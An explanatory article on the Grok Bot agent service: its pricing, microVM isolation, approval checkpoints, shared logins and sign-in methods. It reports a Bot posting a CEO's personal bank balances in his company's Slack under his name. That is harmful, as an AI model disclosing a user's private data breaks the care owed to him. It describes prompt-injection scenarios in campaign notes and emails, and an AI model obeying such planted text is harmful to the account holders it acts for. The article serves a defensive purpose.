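# Grok Bot's cloud computers and human approval checkpoints

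## What Grok Bot is and how a task runs

Grok Bot is a service that runs AI agents on a computer in the cloud. SpaceXAI, the artificial-intelligence arm of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, launched it on 11 August 2026 with Cursor, a company best known for its AI coding tool. An agent is a program in which a language model plans steps, uses tools and takes actions, whereas a chatbot only writes an answer. Each agent in Grok Bot is called a "Bot" and has its own job, conversation and memory. Users message a Bot much as they would a colleague. The Bot signs in to their websites and apps, works there, and asks a person for approval before some actions.

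### Launch, access and price

Grok Bot began as an internal prototype, and most of the evidence in SpaceXAI's launch post, *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026), comes from the company's own staff. One of their Bots processed invoices that arrived in Gmail. An engineering Bot reproduced a bug on screen, filed a ticket and passed the fix to a debugging Bot. The selling point was that a Bot can work in tools that have no good programming interface (API), which programs normally use to send each other requests, because it uses the same pages and buttons as a person.

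Grok Bot launched as a beta for subscribers to SuperGrok Heavy, Cursor Ultra and Cursor Teams Premium, with a waitlist for enterprises. The lowest price for access was $120 a month, according to Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI launches Grok Bot work assistant*. It ran on iPhones and desktop computers, but sources disagree on whether it supported Linux. The Next Web's *SpaceXAI launches Grok Bot as the agent race moves to office work* listed Linux, while Cursor's *Grok Bot*, a documentation page from early September, ruled out a Linux app.

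Access then widened every few weeks. On 21 August, SpaceXAI added SuperGrok Plus, Cursor Pro+ and all Cursor Teams plans, as announced in *Grok Bot is now included with more plans* (2026). By early September, every paid individual Cursor plan included the product. Large companies gained access on 3 September, with two weeks of free use and seats for staff who had no Cursor or Grok account. According to SpaceXAI's *Grok Bot for Enterprise* (2026), thousands of organizations were already using it.

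The biggest price change came on 12 October. SpaceXSI's *Introducing The X Subscription* (2026) set out a single plan covering the Grok chatbot, Grok Bot, Cursor and the social network X, at $30 a month for Premium, $100 for Super and $200 for Ultra. The free and $8 tiers do not include Grok Bot. New customers could therefore start using Grok Bot for a quarter of its launch price. Existing subscribers could keep their old plans, so *SpaceXAI Grok Bot availability just keeps growing* (Parvez, 2026) still warned readers on 8 November about a "jumble of subscription plans".

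Every paid plan includes a weekly usage allowance, and usage beyond it costs extra. On the older Cursor plans, users can cap this extra spending, but the cap does not interrupt a Bot mid-run, so spending can exceed it.

Grok Bot left beta on 2 November with version 1.0. The update made it easier for a team to work with one shared Bot in Slack, Microsoft Teams or a video call (SpaceXSI, *Introducing Grok Bot 1.0*, 2026). It now has apps for macOS, Windows, Linux, iPhone and Android, according to SpaceXSI's *Frequently asked questions*, last updated on 12 November.

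### Who runs it

SpaceXAI and SpaceXSI are the same business. Musk folded his AI company xAI into SpaceX earlier in 2026, and the unit took the name SpaceXAI. Chu (2026), in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*, reported on 4 October that it would become SpaceXSI, after President Trump called for people to use the term "Super Intelligence". The subscription announcement of 12 October used the new name, as did Moon (2026) a day later in *X bundles Premium, Grok and Cursor under a single monthly subscription*. Some journalists kept using the old name into November.

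The company also edited older pages. A post about its customer support, dated 22 September, already uses the name that Musk announced in October. The date on a company page is therefore weak evidence that its text hasn't changed since, which matters because the product's rules changed quickly.

Cursor was still a separate company when work on the product began. In July, Peers described it in *SpaceX Makes AI Advances, With a Little Help From Cursor* as a "soon-to-be subsidiary" that had just introduced a model, Grok 4.5, with SpaceXAI. Cursor joined the company on 14 August, three days after Grok Bot's launch, according to the customer-support post (SpaceXSI, 2026).

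Grok Bot relies on Cursor for much of its infrastructure. Users sign in with a Cursor account, the Bots' computers run in Cursor's cloud, and Cursor's servers store the credentials for the apps that users connect. Users cannot delete a Grok Bot account without also deleting their Cursor account. Grok Bot is a separate product from the Grok chat app. The two have separate usage limits on the older plans but share a weekly usage pool on The X Subscription.

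Users cannot choose which language model does the work. Grok Bot picks one for each task, from SpaceXSI's own models or from those of outside providers on a published list, and the choice can differ from one request to the next. The app does not show which model handled a request, so someone supervising a Bot is not told when the model changes. If a company restricts its staff to certain models in Cursor, the restriction does not carry over to Grok Bot.

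### One task from start to finish

An invented example shows how the parts work together. Its steps follow the FAQ and *Use the computer and apps*, SpaceXSI's guide to how Bots operate software.

A marketing manager runs advertisements on two platforms and keeps the planned spending in a Google spreadsheet. Actual spending no longer matches the plan, so she messages a Bot from her phone and asks it to compare the two for October, explain the differences and draft a change to November's budget. She does not have to build a workflow first. If she wanted the same check every month, she could turn it into a Routine, which the Bot starts on a schedule or after an event without a new message from her.

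The Bot does the work on her cloud computer. This is a virtual machine, a computer that exists as software on a larger physical one and has its own operating system, files and programs. Grok Bot uses a small kind called a microVM. The cloud computer has a browser, a command line and file storage, and it keeps running when she closes her laptop. It belongs to her account rather than to each Bot. She can open a preview to watch the clicks and typing as they happen.

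The spreadsheet is the easy part because Google Sheets is available as a connected app, a service that the Bot reaches through a structured interface after the user has authorized it once. The Bot never receives the authorization token, the digital key to the account. It also gains no permissions that the manager lacks, so if a colleague shared the spreadsheet with her as view-only, the Bot can read it but not edit it.

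One of the advertising platforms has no connected app, so the Bot falls back on computer use. It looks at the screen, moves the pointer, clicks and types, as a person would. SpaceXSI recommends a connected app wherever one exists, since clicking through a website is less reliable. Some websites also block traffic from cloud computers, in which case the Bot passes the step to the user.

The Bot must be signed in to the manager's account before it can read anything on the platform. It often already is, because the cloud computer keeps browser sessions from one task to the next, so a sign-in from last week may still work today. A browser session is the period when a website treats a browser as signed in, usually because the browser stores a small file, called a cookie, and sends it with each request.

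If the session has expired, the Bot looks for a login first in the Vault, Grok Bot's store of saved passwords and payment cards, and then in a password manager that the user has connected. If neither has one, it puts a Secure Form in the chat, and the manager types her password there. The software fills the values from the Vault or the form into the web page without showing them to the model. These methods don't work for some checks, such as a passkey, a company's single sign-on page, or a CAPTCHA that the Bot can't get past. For those, the manager does a Takeover, in which she controls the cloud computer herself until the blocked step is done, then tells the Bot to continue.

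The Bot then opens campaign reports, exports figures and perhaps searches her email for an invoice that explains a gap. Any of that text could come from a stranger, which makes prompt injection possible. Prompt injection is text in a web page, email or file that tries to make an agent follow someone else's instructions. For example, a campaign note might contain an instruction for AI assistants to raise the daily limit. A language model receives both the manager's request and the note as text, so it can mistake the note for a command. A chatbot that made this mistake might give a bad answer, but a Bot with an open session on an advertising account could spend money.

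After finishing the comparison, the Bot writes its proposed budget into a new sheet, which doesn't move any money. If it then tries to enter the new figure on the advertising platform, Auto Review, a separate model that checks a Bot's actions before they run, can allow the action, refuse it or refer it to the user. If the action is referred, an approval card describing it appears in the chat, and the Bot waits for the manager to approve or decline. The Bot then finishes the task according to her decision and reports back in the same conversation with the explanation she wanted. Its files and open sessions stay on the computer for the next job.

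The manager should not assume that card will appear. As of 12 November, SpaceXSI says that sensitive or consequential actions "can stop for approval", depending on the tool, the risk and the user's own rules. She can make the card more likely to appear by writing a Custom Rule, a plain-language instruction that tells Auto Review to ask before any budget change.

She can also write the stopping point into the request, as Cursor does in its sample task for beginners. In that task, the Bot pulls a list of sales prospects, researches the top five, writes messages to them and leaves the drafts for the user to approve by the next morning. The user's wording sets the point of human review before Auto Review has anything to judge, but the Bot still has to follow the instruction.

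### What is left for the person to decide

SpaceXAI marketed Grok Bot by emphasizing how seldom it interrupts users. In the launch post, an employee in operations recalls checking on the Bots every 15 minutes at first and later leaving them alone. A colleague in sales describes a workflow that now runs without any verifying or reviewing. With version 1.0, the company also promoted Bots that notice unfinished work and offer to take it on. On the current product page, *Meet Grok Bot*, the company says they get started "before anyone asks".

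The company's support department introduced Grok Bot more carefully. Staff first limited it to internal notes on customers' tickets and required a person to approve every action that would change anything. They loosened these restrictions as the results became more reliable, and added records of each run so they could find where a mistake began. This is a sensible way to introduce an agent, and it takes much more attention than the testimonials suggest.

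eWeek's *SpaceXAI's Grok Bot Runs Workplace Tasks on Its Own Cloud Computer* (2026) argued on the second day that the important change for a company was the authority it would be delegating. Buyers needed to know whose identity a Bot uses, what permissions it gets, which actions require approval and how to revoke its access. As of 12 August, SpaceXAI had published no Bot-specific documentation on saved logins, action logs or approval policies, though much of it now exists.

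At the September enterprise launch, SpaceXAI wrote that a Bot has no access by default and reaches only the accounts that a user signs it into. This limits which accounts a Bot can reach, but it does much less to limit what the Bot can do in them, because a website generally lets a signed-in browser do everything the account holder can. A manager who lets a Bot read her advertising reports also lets it change her budgets, unless her account is restricted. Since the Bot interrupts her only sometimes, her protection then depends on the review model, her own rules and whether she notices a problem in time.

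## How the cloud computer works

A user's Bots share one cloud computer, which is a Firecracker microVM. Amazon Web Services built Firecracker to run programs from many customers on one physical server while keeping them isolated from each other. Grok Bot needs the same isolation because its machines hold people's files and logged-in sessions for their accounts.

### Why each user gets a microVM

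Cloud providers used to choose between virtual machines and containers to keep customers' programs separate. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020), the AWS team's paper on its system of the same name, describes virtual machines as secure but resource-heavy, and containers as lighter but less secure. A container is a group of programs that the operating system isolates from the rest of the server. All the containers on a server share one kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, files and devices.

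A microVM has its own kernel. Engineers call the physical server's system the host and the system inside the microVM the guest. The two work together like this:

1. Firecracker runs as a program on a Linux host. It asks KVM, the part of the Linux kernel that handles virtual machines, to set up memory and virtual processors.
2. Firecracker loads a guest kernel directly into that memory and starts it, without the BIOS and bootloader that start an ordinary computer.
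3. The guest's programs, such as the browser, run on the real processor but send their requests for files and memory to the guest kernel. The processor's virtualization features keep them out of the host's memory.
4. When the guest needs something from outside, such as a network connection, its kernel uses a virtual device. KVM intercepts the access, pauses the virtual processor and hands control to Firecracker, which does the device's work in software. KVM then resumes the guest.

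*Are Unikernels Ready for Serverless on the Edge?* (2024) describes this hand-off between KVM and the monitor, the program that manages the virtual machine and emulates its hardware. The paper also explains that containers share a kernel, so a flaw in it threatens all of them even if an operator limits which kernel functions they can use.

If a malicious web page takes over the browser on one user's cloud computer, the attacker can attack only the microVM's guest kernel, and controlling that kernel gives no access to anyone else's machine. Escaping the microVM takes another flaw, in Firecracker or in KVM. In a container, the attacker could go on to attack the kernel shared with every other customer on the server. The microVM also makes it less dangerous that Bots can, by default, run commands as root, the Linux account with full control, because root in the guest has no power over the host.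 *SideKernel* (2026), a paper on sandboxes for coding agents, bases its security case on the same barrier and notes that the commercial agent platforms E2B and Vercel Sandbox also use Firecracker.

Firecracker's small size also helps, because less code leaves fewer places for flaws. When AWS presented it, Firecracker had about 50,000 lines of code, compared with more than 1.4 million for QEMU, a monitor commonly used with KVM. According to Amazon Science's *How AWS’s Firecracker virtual machines work* (2020), one server could start up to 150 microVMs a second and run thousands at once. This makes it affordable to give every customer a separate machine.

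The engineers achieved this by leaving out features, including support for USB, speakers and displays. The Bots work by looking at a screen, even though the virtual machine has no display hardware. Software inside the virtual machine probably draws the screen image in memory without sending it to a monitor.

SpaceXSI assures customers that each user's microVM has its own kernel, memory and virtual devices, and that no user can reach another's. The assurance appears in xAI's *Grok Bot security FAQ*, on the documentation site that SpaceXSI inherited from xAI. The architecture supports this claim but can't guarantee it. Firecracker's developers warn in the project description on Lib.rs, a catalog of Rust software, that safe sharing between customers depends on a well-configured Linux host. Cursor names Firecracker in its documentation but doesn't describe how it configures the hosts.

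The microVM also offers little protection against the prompt injection described earlier. A Bot that follows instructions hidden in a campaign note doesn't need to escape the microVM to do harm, because the marketing manager's advertising account is already open in the browser inside it.

### From the app to the model and back

Cursor's *Grok Bot for Teams and Enterprise* describes the Grok Bot desktop and phone apps as "thin clients", meaning they handle chat, review and approvals while the work runs elsewhere. When the manager asks for her budget comparison, the app sends the message to Cursor's servers, which apply any rules her company has set, choose a language model and send it the request.

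The Bot runs commands and clicks on pages on the cloud computer. When it needs a connected app, such as Google Sheets, Cursor's servers call the app and give the model only the result, according to xAI's *Grok Bot security*, which SpaceXSI last updated on 23 November. Many of these apps use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI systems to outside tools. Users can also add MCP servers, the programs that provide such tools, and some of these servers run on the cloud computer.

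A Bot can therefore reach the same service through a connected app or through the cloud browser. If the manager disconnects Google Sheets but stays signed in to Google in the cloud browser, the Bot can still open the spreadsheet there. If she signs out of the browser but leaves the app connected, the Bot can still read the spreadsheet through Cursor's servers. To end its access, she has to disconnect the app and sign out of the browser.

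Some of her data also leaves Cursor's systems, because the model may belong to an outside provider. Under Cursor's agreements, these providers do not keep prompts or answers, though they may store material that their abuse and safety filters flag for investigation.

### How a Bot uses a screen

Computer use is a loop. Software takes a screenshot and gives it to the model, along with the task and a record of earlier steps. The model picks one action, such as clicking a point on the screen, typing a number or scrolling down. Software carries out the action on the cloud computer and takes a new screenshot, which the model uses to check the result and choose the next step. The loop ends when the model judges the task complete, gets stuck or has to wait for a person.

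SpaceXSI's user guides describe the cloud computer's visible actions, such as clicking, typing and navigating. The inner loop is clearest in Action Recording, an optional log for companies, which counts the actions and screenshots in each computer-use session.

On the advertising platform, the manager's Bot might see a campaign list, click on "October", find that a cookie notice now covers the page, close the notice and click again. A person does this without thinking, but the Bot needs another screenshot and another decision for each correction, and with each decision it could misread a number or press the wrong button. The page can also change after the Bot takes the screenshot, so that the click lands on something else.

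This is why SpaceXSI recommends a connected app where one exists. Through Google Sheets, the Bot can read a range of cells directly, without finding them on a screen. When a Bot reaches the sign-in page of a service that has an app, it uses the app if the user has connected it and otherwise offers to connect it. A Bot that needs to edit a Google Doc but has only Google Drive connected adds the Google Docs app before resorting to the browser.

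However, apps cover only some of what a website can do. The Google Calendar app can create an event but can't change the waiting-room settings of its video call. The Power BI app can read a company's reports but not change them. A Bot can try the browser for missing functions like these and for services with no app.

The command line suits work on files and code. If the manager's Bot has exported 30 campaign reports, it can write a short script to combine them. This is faster than opening each report on screen, and someone can check the script. Bots can also use a tool to fetch web pages without clicking through them, and they can search public posts on X without the user's account. Bots can pass larger coding jobs to Cursor's Cloud Agents, which run on separate computers.

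Each Bot has its own screen on the shared computer and can run one computer-use task there at a time. Two Bots can therefore use browsers at the same time without interfering with each other's pointer.

### What the computer keeps

The cloud computer has a folder called /workspace for files that should last. Files there, browser sessions and supported logins normally survive when Cursor updates or rebuilds the machine, but temporary folders and any programs a Bot installed may be lost. Grok Bot also doesn't save certain project folders, such as Python virtual environments, which hold the add-on packages a program needs. A Bot can usually reinstall those packages, but it takes time, and a Routine that depends on an installed program may fail after an update.

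Conversations are stored elsewhere, so even a command that deletes every file on the computer does not affect them. Grok Bot also keeps a durable copy of synced files, which usually lets it restore them when the computer reopens. This copy is not a full backup, and customers cannot restore their computer to a chosen point in time. An idle computer hibernates without deleting anything.

When something goes wrong, or a new version is ready, the user has three controls. SpaceXSI gave their effects as follows on 12 November:

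| Control | What happens | What remains | What can be lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update, software only | Grok Bot's own software moves to the latest version | Everything, including installed programs | Nothing |
| Update, whole computer | A new version replaces the machine | Bots, files and logins | Installed programs and packages |
| Recover | Grok Bot saves what it can, then builds a new machine from saved data; running work stops | Saved Bots, files and logins | Installed programs and packages, plus very recent changes if Grok Bot could not reach the machine to save them |
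| Reset | Grok Bot builds a new machine from the last saved data; running work stops | Saved Bots, files and logins | The same as for Recover |

Reset does not wipe the computer. xAI's *Settings and notifications* describes it as the same rebuild as Recover, but calls it a last resort. Users have to delete any confidential files they want removed and sign out of any website they no longer want a Bot to access. If an attack has led a Bot to save a harmful script in /workspace, a Reset may well restore the script along with everything else.

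Logins are less durable than the table suggests. The security FAQ warns that sign-in sessions can drop when Cursor rebuilds the computer, and many websites also end sessions on their own schedule. A Bot working overnight is therefore likely to get stuck at a login page now and then.

If the computer stops responding, SpaceXSI advises users to wait and retry, then restart the app, then try Update, Recover and Reset in that order. A late October version of Cursor's *Work with Grok Bot* put Recover before Update. The newer order makes more sense, since a software update may fix the fault without affecting installed programs. Users whose Bots have recently disappeared, or whose files have failed to save, should contact support before using Recover or Reset.

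### Watching a Bot work

The live preview opens from the right-hand panel of a conversation and shows the Bot's current status. Users can also watch and take control from the phone app, according to *A deep dive into Grok Bot*.

All of a Bot's work runs in the cloud, so it continues when the user closes the preview or the app. This is convenient for a two-hour job, but to stop a Bot that is doing something wrong, the user has to send it a message such as "Stop now". Stopping does not undo what the Bot has already done.

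The live view is also easy to miss. The conversation shows which tools a Bot used and which files it made, but the log that companies can turn on leaves out screenshots, clicks and typed text. A user who wants visual evidence can ask the Bot beforehand to save screenshots at important points. In the manager's case, screenshots of the budget page before and after a change would answer most questions.

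### When a Bot uses the user's own computer

Work on the cloud computer normally does not affect the user's own machine. But a Bot can ask, through the desktop app, to run commands on that machine, read its files, and move files to or from the cloud. It might do this to get a contract stored only on the user's laptop.

xAI's *Approvals, security, and privacy* sets out three settings for this:

- "Ask every time" is the default. A card shows the exact command, and the Bot waits for an answer.
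- "Always allow" lets Bots run commands without asking.
- "Never allow" turns the capability off.

Each desktop has its own setting. A company can impose a stricter limit but can't loosen the user's choice. The first request a user sees covers all Bots, not only the one in the conversation, so someone who presses "Always allow" to get through a single task also gives every other Bot on the account access to that machine.

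SpaceXSI recommends "Never allow" unless a Bot has a specific reason to work on local files. That is good advice because the microVM doesn't protect the user's own machine from commands that run there, and that machine may hold family photos, tax records and saved passwords. SpaceXSI also treats this setting as separate from Auto Review, which covers the cloud computer. If a user chooses "Always allow", Auto Review may not catch a bad command on their own machine.

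A second setting, "Route traffic through this computer", sends new web connections from the cloud computer through the user's desktop, so they reach websites from the desktop's network address. By default, cloud computers connect to the internet from a set of addresses that all Grok Bot customers share, and some websites block these because they are data-center addresses.

The Bot's browser still runs in the cloud, and routing doesn't give the Bot permission to run commands on the desktop. But routing makes the Bot harder to tell apart from its user. The Bot already works in the manager's account, and with routing on, its visits to the advertising platform also come from her usual address, so the platform's records may not show which of them changed a budget.

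Only one desktop can carry the traffic at a time, and Grok Bot blocks private network addresses on this route unless the user's organization has allowed them. Large companies can also force routing on for everyone. The traffic then doesn't switch back to the cloud route when none of the user's desktops is connected, so the Bot loses access to the routed websites. A Bot normally keeps working when the laptop is closed, but in this case the task may continue without access to the websites it needs.

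Without routing, a company's usual network filters don't inspect the cloud computer's internet traffic. That traffic leaves from Cursor's addresses and bypasses the gateway that inspects traffic from employees' devices, as Cursor's *Configure TLS-inspecting proxies* explains.

### What users cannot see or choose

SpaceXSI and Cursor say little in their documentation about the machine's hardware. According to the newsletter Daily Dose of DS, one user inspected a machine and found Debian, a version of Linux, with about eight virtual processors, 16 gigabytes of memory, roughly 100 gigabytes of disk space and no graphics processor. This is a second-hand report about one machine, and Cursor could change any of these specifications. The use of Linux is consistent with Firecracker, which can't run Windows.

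The computer runs in the United States on Cursor's infrastructure, and customers can't move it. A company can't host it on its own servers, supply its own system image or get dedicated network addresses. A firm that must keep its data in Europe therefore can't do so by changing a setting.

Grok Bot's choice of model is harder to judge from outside. SpaceXSI says Grok Bot uses whichever model is most likely to produce the best outcome for each task, but doesn't explain how it decides. It gives Anthropic's Opus 5.5 as an example. Usage records show only "Grok Bot", not the model used. SpaceXSI also doesn't promise to keep the same suppliers.

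The model running a Bot may change without the user knowing. This may not matter for simple jobs, but it matters more when someone is deciding how far to trust a Bot, since models differ in how well they read a screen and how easily hidden instructions mislead them. If a manager's Bot handles ten budget comparisons correctly in October, she has learned something about the service as it ran that month, but a different model may do the same job in November.

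## What separate Bots share and how to keep work apart

A user who creates one Bot for expenses and another for Slack gets two conversations and two job descriptions, but both Bots work on the same cloud computer with the same logins. Giving them different jobs doesn't stop either one from using what the other can reach.

### One computer per user

Reports in launch week said each Bot had its own computer, an easy mistake given the company's language. eWeek's headline described Grok Bot as working "on Its Own Cloud Computer", which could mean one computer per user or one per Bot. By late August, SpaceXAI's launch post said more exactly that Bots "share a computer of their own".

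SpaceXSI's current documentation, an FAQ dated 12 November, states that all Bots on an account share one persistent cloud computer and tells users not to treat separate Bots as a security boundary. The same FAQ also describes Bots as working "on their own cloud computer", but this is in answer to a question about whether they use the customer's machine, so "their own" means only that the computer is not the customer's. The phrase's double meaning probably explains much of the early confusion.

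There is no good evidence that the design changed. SpaceXAI did edit the launch post, because the version that the blogger Michael Tsai quoted on 28 September listed some plans as "available today" even though they were added after the launch. The company may also have edited the sentence about computers to make it clearer. A shared computer also fits SpaceXAI's advertising, which from the start promoted Bots that pass work to each other.

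Team Bots, which several members of a team can talk to, are an exception. They have a computer of their own for group conversations.

### What each Bot has to itself

| | Separate for each Bot | Shared by all of a user's Bots |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Conversation, learned role and most of what it remembers | A few facts about the user, such as name and time zone |
| Computer | Its own screen | Files, browser cookies and signed-in sessions |
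| Access to services | Nothing | Connected apps, command-line credentials and the Bots' email address |
| Scheduled work | Its own Routines | Nothing |

Command-line credentials are keys that let a program use a service without a browser, such as the key a developer uses to access a company's code. They are stored on the computer, so any Bot that can run commands there can use them.

SpaceXSI calls the Bots' screens separate work surfaces and says outright that they are not security boundaries.

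Bots' memories are also not fully separate, because information can pass between Bots through shared files, browser sessions, group messages and direct handoffs. For example, a Bot that has never discussed salaries can learn them by opening a spreadsheet that another Bot saved. Users can ask a Bot "What do you remember about me?", but the answer won't include everything the Bot could open.

Connected apps also belong to the account, so every Bot can use them. Some apps accept a second account. For example, a user can connect two Notion workspaces and label them "work" and "personal". The labels help her tell a Bot which workspace to use, but they don't stop it from using the other.

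### Why one sign-in serves every Bot

When the expenses Bot signs in to a bank's website, the session cookie stays in the browser that all the Bots share. If the Slack Bot then opens the same website, the browser sends that cookie and the website shows the account. The cookie doesn't identify which Bot is using the browser, so the bank can't restrict access to the expenses Bot.

This saves the user from signing in again for each Bot, but signing out also affects all of them. If she signs out of the bank on Friday, the expenses Bot may get stuck at the login page when its Monday Routine starts.

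Shared sessions also make prompt injection more dangerous. If an email from a stranger tricks a Bot into following hidden instructions, that Bot can open the bank session the expenses Bot left behind, even if its own job doesn't involve money. It could also save a misleading file for another Bot to find later. A common security precaution is to keep software that reads untrusted material away from valuable accounts. Creating a separate inbox Bot doesn't do that, because it has the same access as the other Bots.

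Deleting a Bot removes its profile, conversation and Routines, but the files it saved and the logins it used may remain because they belong to the computer. The conversation is the easiest place to see what the Bot worked on, so it is safer to ask the Bot which files it saved and which websites it used, remove the files, and sign out of the websites before deleting the Bot.

### The case for sharing

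SpaceXAI says Bots share a computer so that they can hand work to each other. In its launch post, the company described employees who ran several Bots at once, with a "chief of staff" Bot managing specialists in areas such as email, expenses, recruiting and bug fixes. The aim was to spare the user from being the middleman.

Sharing lets a writing Bot open a spreadsheet that a research Bot saved a minute earlier, without the user having to download it, upload it again or sign in to anything.

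Most handoffs between Bots need only a file or a message, but Grok Bot shares much more. A writing Bot that needs one spreadsheet also gets access to the bank session, the code credentials and the mailbox. A narrower design could share a single folder and keep browser sessions separate, though users would then have to sign in more often.

Grok Bot's specialists have different instructions but the same access, so thinking of them as a team may also mislead people. In an office, a recruiter normally can't open the finance director's bank account.

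### How Shane Mac's bank data reached his company's Slack

A Grok Bot posted the personal bank balances of Shane Mac, a technology founder and chief executive, in his company's Slack. Mac described the incident on X and included screenshots of his conversation with the Bot. He wrote that it had happened "last Thursday", probably 1 October. Tangermann (2026) quoted the post and the screenshots on 7 October in *Man Says He Was Mortified When His AI Agent Posted His Bank*.

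The post, a "monthly financial audit", appeared in a channel for the company's executives. Besides the balances, it detailed Mac's spending, including his card payments and the cost of turning a barn into a home gym, down to the drains for a septic tank. When Mac confronted the Bot, it replied "That's on me" and said it was checking the channel and would delete the post if it was still there.

Mac stressed that the Bot had posted "As me". According to SpaceXSI, Grok Bot's Slack app normally posts as the Slack user who connected it, in any channel where that user can post. Mac's colleagues would therefore have seen the Bot's message under their chief executive's name.

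How the data got from the bank to Slack is less certain. Ancell (2026), in *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack*, attributed the leak to agents sharing one cloud computer, and the article's subheading says Mac "should've read the fine print". That explanation is plausible, since one Bot could have saved the audit it prepared and another could have found the file and posted it.

A shared computer wasn't necessary, though. Connected apps are available to every Bot, so a single Bot with access to Mac's finances and his Slack could have read the balances and posted them without saving a file. SpaceXAI had just made this easier with an integration that links bank, card and investment accounts, announced on 26 September and reported in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok Bot's Finance Integration Puts AI Inside Your Bank and Brokerage* (2026). It uses Plaid, a company that connects bank accounts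 to other software. It isn't clear whether Mac used this integration or had a Bot sign in to his bank's website.

How to prevent a repeat depends on how the data leaked. If one Bot found another's file, separate computers would have stopped the leak. If the data went from one connected app to another, separate computers would not have helped, and Mac would have needed separate app connections.

It is also unclear whether SpaceXAI ever explained the incident publicly. In late August, Musk had written, "If Grok Bot messes up, we will make you whole," according to an article carried by the brokerage Webull. A user had been considering connecting Grok Bot to a bank account to track spending, pay bills and move money. The company's documentation at the time recommended requiring approval for purchases and financial transfers.

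Neither the promise nor the advice fits Mac's case well, because his Bot didn't buy or transfer anything. A company can refund a mistaken payment, but it can't undo the disclosure of a bank balance to colleagues. The November FAQ is more useful here because it lists sending and publishing among the actions for which users should write an "Ask first" rule.

### Keeping a finance Bot and a Slack Bot apart

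This can easily happen without an attacker. For example, a business owner might have a finance Bot for her personal accounts and a Slack Bot for company announcements.

1. On Monday, she signs the finance Bot in to her bank. It downloads her statements and saves a summary called "October" in the shared /workspace folder.
2. On Friday, she asks the Slack Bot to post "the October numbers" in the leadership channel. She means the company's sales.
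3. The Slack Bot searches the shared files, finds the summary and assumes it is the right document.
4. The Slack app posts her personal finances under her own name.

The Slack Bot misunderstood one request, but it had permission for every step. The owner can reduce the risk in several ways:

| Remedy | What it prevents | What remains possible | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign out of the bank and delete the files | Another Bot using the old session or opening the summary | A Bot may sign in again with a saved login or use a connected finance app | She has to remember after every job |
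| Connect accounts with limited permissions | Anything those accounts aren't allowed to do | Every Bot can still use what the accounts do allow | Setup in each service, where the service supports it |
| Create a second Cursor user | Bots on one account using the other's files, sessions and apps | Leaks through any service she connects to both | Another plan or seat, and no automatic handoffs |

The standard advice in SpaceXAI's *Grok Bot for teams and enterprises* is to sign out and remove sensitive files. This is free, but it works only if she does it every time. Even then, the Slack Bot may be able to sign in again if her bank password is in the Vault. If she used the Finance integration, she also has to disconnect it.

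Limited accounts protect the owner even when she forgets to clean up. Companies often create a service account, which is meant for software instead of a person, and give it only the permissions it needs. If she connects a Slack account that belongs only to the announcements channel, no Bot can use that connection to post in the leadership channel.

The Slack restriction would have done more to prevent a leak like Mac's than a view-only bank login. A view-only login would stop a Bot from moving money, but the Bot could still read the balance, which was enough to cause the leak. Even with the Slack restriction, her personal finances could end up in the announcements channel, because all her Bots share the restricted account too.

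Creating a second Cursor user is the strongest of these remedies, and SpaceXAI recommends it when work needs its own computer and credentials. The owner opens another account with a different email address and moves the finance work there. The two users' computers are isolated from each other, as any two customers' are, so the Slack Bot won't find the bank summary when it searches files on Friday.

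She can switch between the accounts in the desktop app, but the second one needs its own access to Grok Bot. The two also can't share a 1Password account, because 1Password connects to only one Grok Bot account at a time. She has to maintain the separation herself, and would lose it if she connected her bank to both accounts.

She also loses the easy handoffs and has to copy any figure she wants to share from the finance account herself. That seems reasonable for personal bank data and a company's Slack, since copying the figure gives her a chance to notice that it is the wrong one. For two Bots that research the same public market, it would be a nuisance with little benefit.

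Cursor follows a similar principle with Team Secrets, the passwords and keys that large companies can supply to their setup scripts. If one person's computer runs setup scripts from two teams, Cursor withholds both teams' secrets, because each team's scripts could otherwise read the other team's secrets. Cursor doesn't take the same precaution between one person's Bots.

### Which computer a Team Bot uses

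SpaceXAI was promoting Team Bots as new by 30 September, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok Bot adds team workspaces, Plaid finance tools, and voice calls* (2026). A Team Bot serves several people, so the computer it uses depends on where someone talks to it.

A Team Bot usually works on a member's computer when that member talks to it in their own chat or in a direct message on Slack. It can use the member's connected accounts after asking, and the work counts toward the member's usage. The conversation is private, even from the Bot's owner and its Managers, who help run it. In a Slack channel, a thread or any group chat, the Bot works on its own computer.

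Suppose a salesman asks a Team Bot in a direct message to compare two contracts. The Bot usually saves its comparison on his computer, where his personal Bots can open it. If he makes the same request in the sales channel, the file goes on the Team Bot's computer. There, the Bot can't access the websites he has signed in to on his own computer.

This makes a Team Bot a fairly good way to keep company announcements separate from personal finances. If it is used in channels and given only company accounts, its computer won't have the owner's bank session. But she would also have to disconnect Slack from her personal account, or her finance Bot could still post in Slack as her.

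When the owner or a Manager of a Team Bot adds a secret, app or file, it becomes available in every teammate's chat. For example, if a Manager adds a salary spreadsheet so the Bot can answer one question, every teammate can ask the Bot about it.

A Team Bot may be available to more people than its Manager expects, because SpaceXAI's Slack Workspace Access setting lets people in a company's Slack use certain Team Bots even if they aren't on the Grok Bot team. The setting is on by default and generally applies to Bots shared with the whole organization. It excludes Slack guests and channels shared with other businesses.

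SpaceXAI is more cautious about Managers' own logins. A Manager can share one with a Team Bot only if an administrator has turned on Allow Shared Logins, which is off by default. Everyone who uses the Bot then acts through the Manager's account, including when they change something. If a colleague asks the Bot to delete a customer record, the database will probably show that the Manager deleted it.

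Someone who wants to share only a Bot's instructions can publish a copy of the Bot. The recipient gets the configuration but not the creator's computer, logins or conversations. Anyone with the link can see the configuration, so the creator needs to remove passwords and confidential details before publishing.

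## Letting a Bot sign in and pay

Grok Bot hides saved passwords from the language model, but this doesn't limit what a Bot can do once it has signed in. Payments work similarly, but their rules have changed more since launch, and a purchase may now go through without anyone approving it.

### How a Bot signs in

If a Bot has no open session or connected app for a service, it tries four methods in this order:

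| Method | What the user does | What the model sees | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vault | Saves the login once, then nothing | Which logins she has saved, but not the passwords | The saved login and an open session |
| Password manager, such as 1Password | Approves the login the first time | Not the password | Permission to use that login again, and an open session |
| Secure Form | Types the login into a form in the chat | Not what she typed | An open session |
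| Takeover | Completes the step herself on the cloud computer | The signed-in page when the Bot resumes | An open session |

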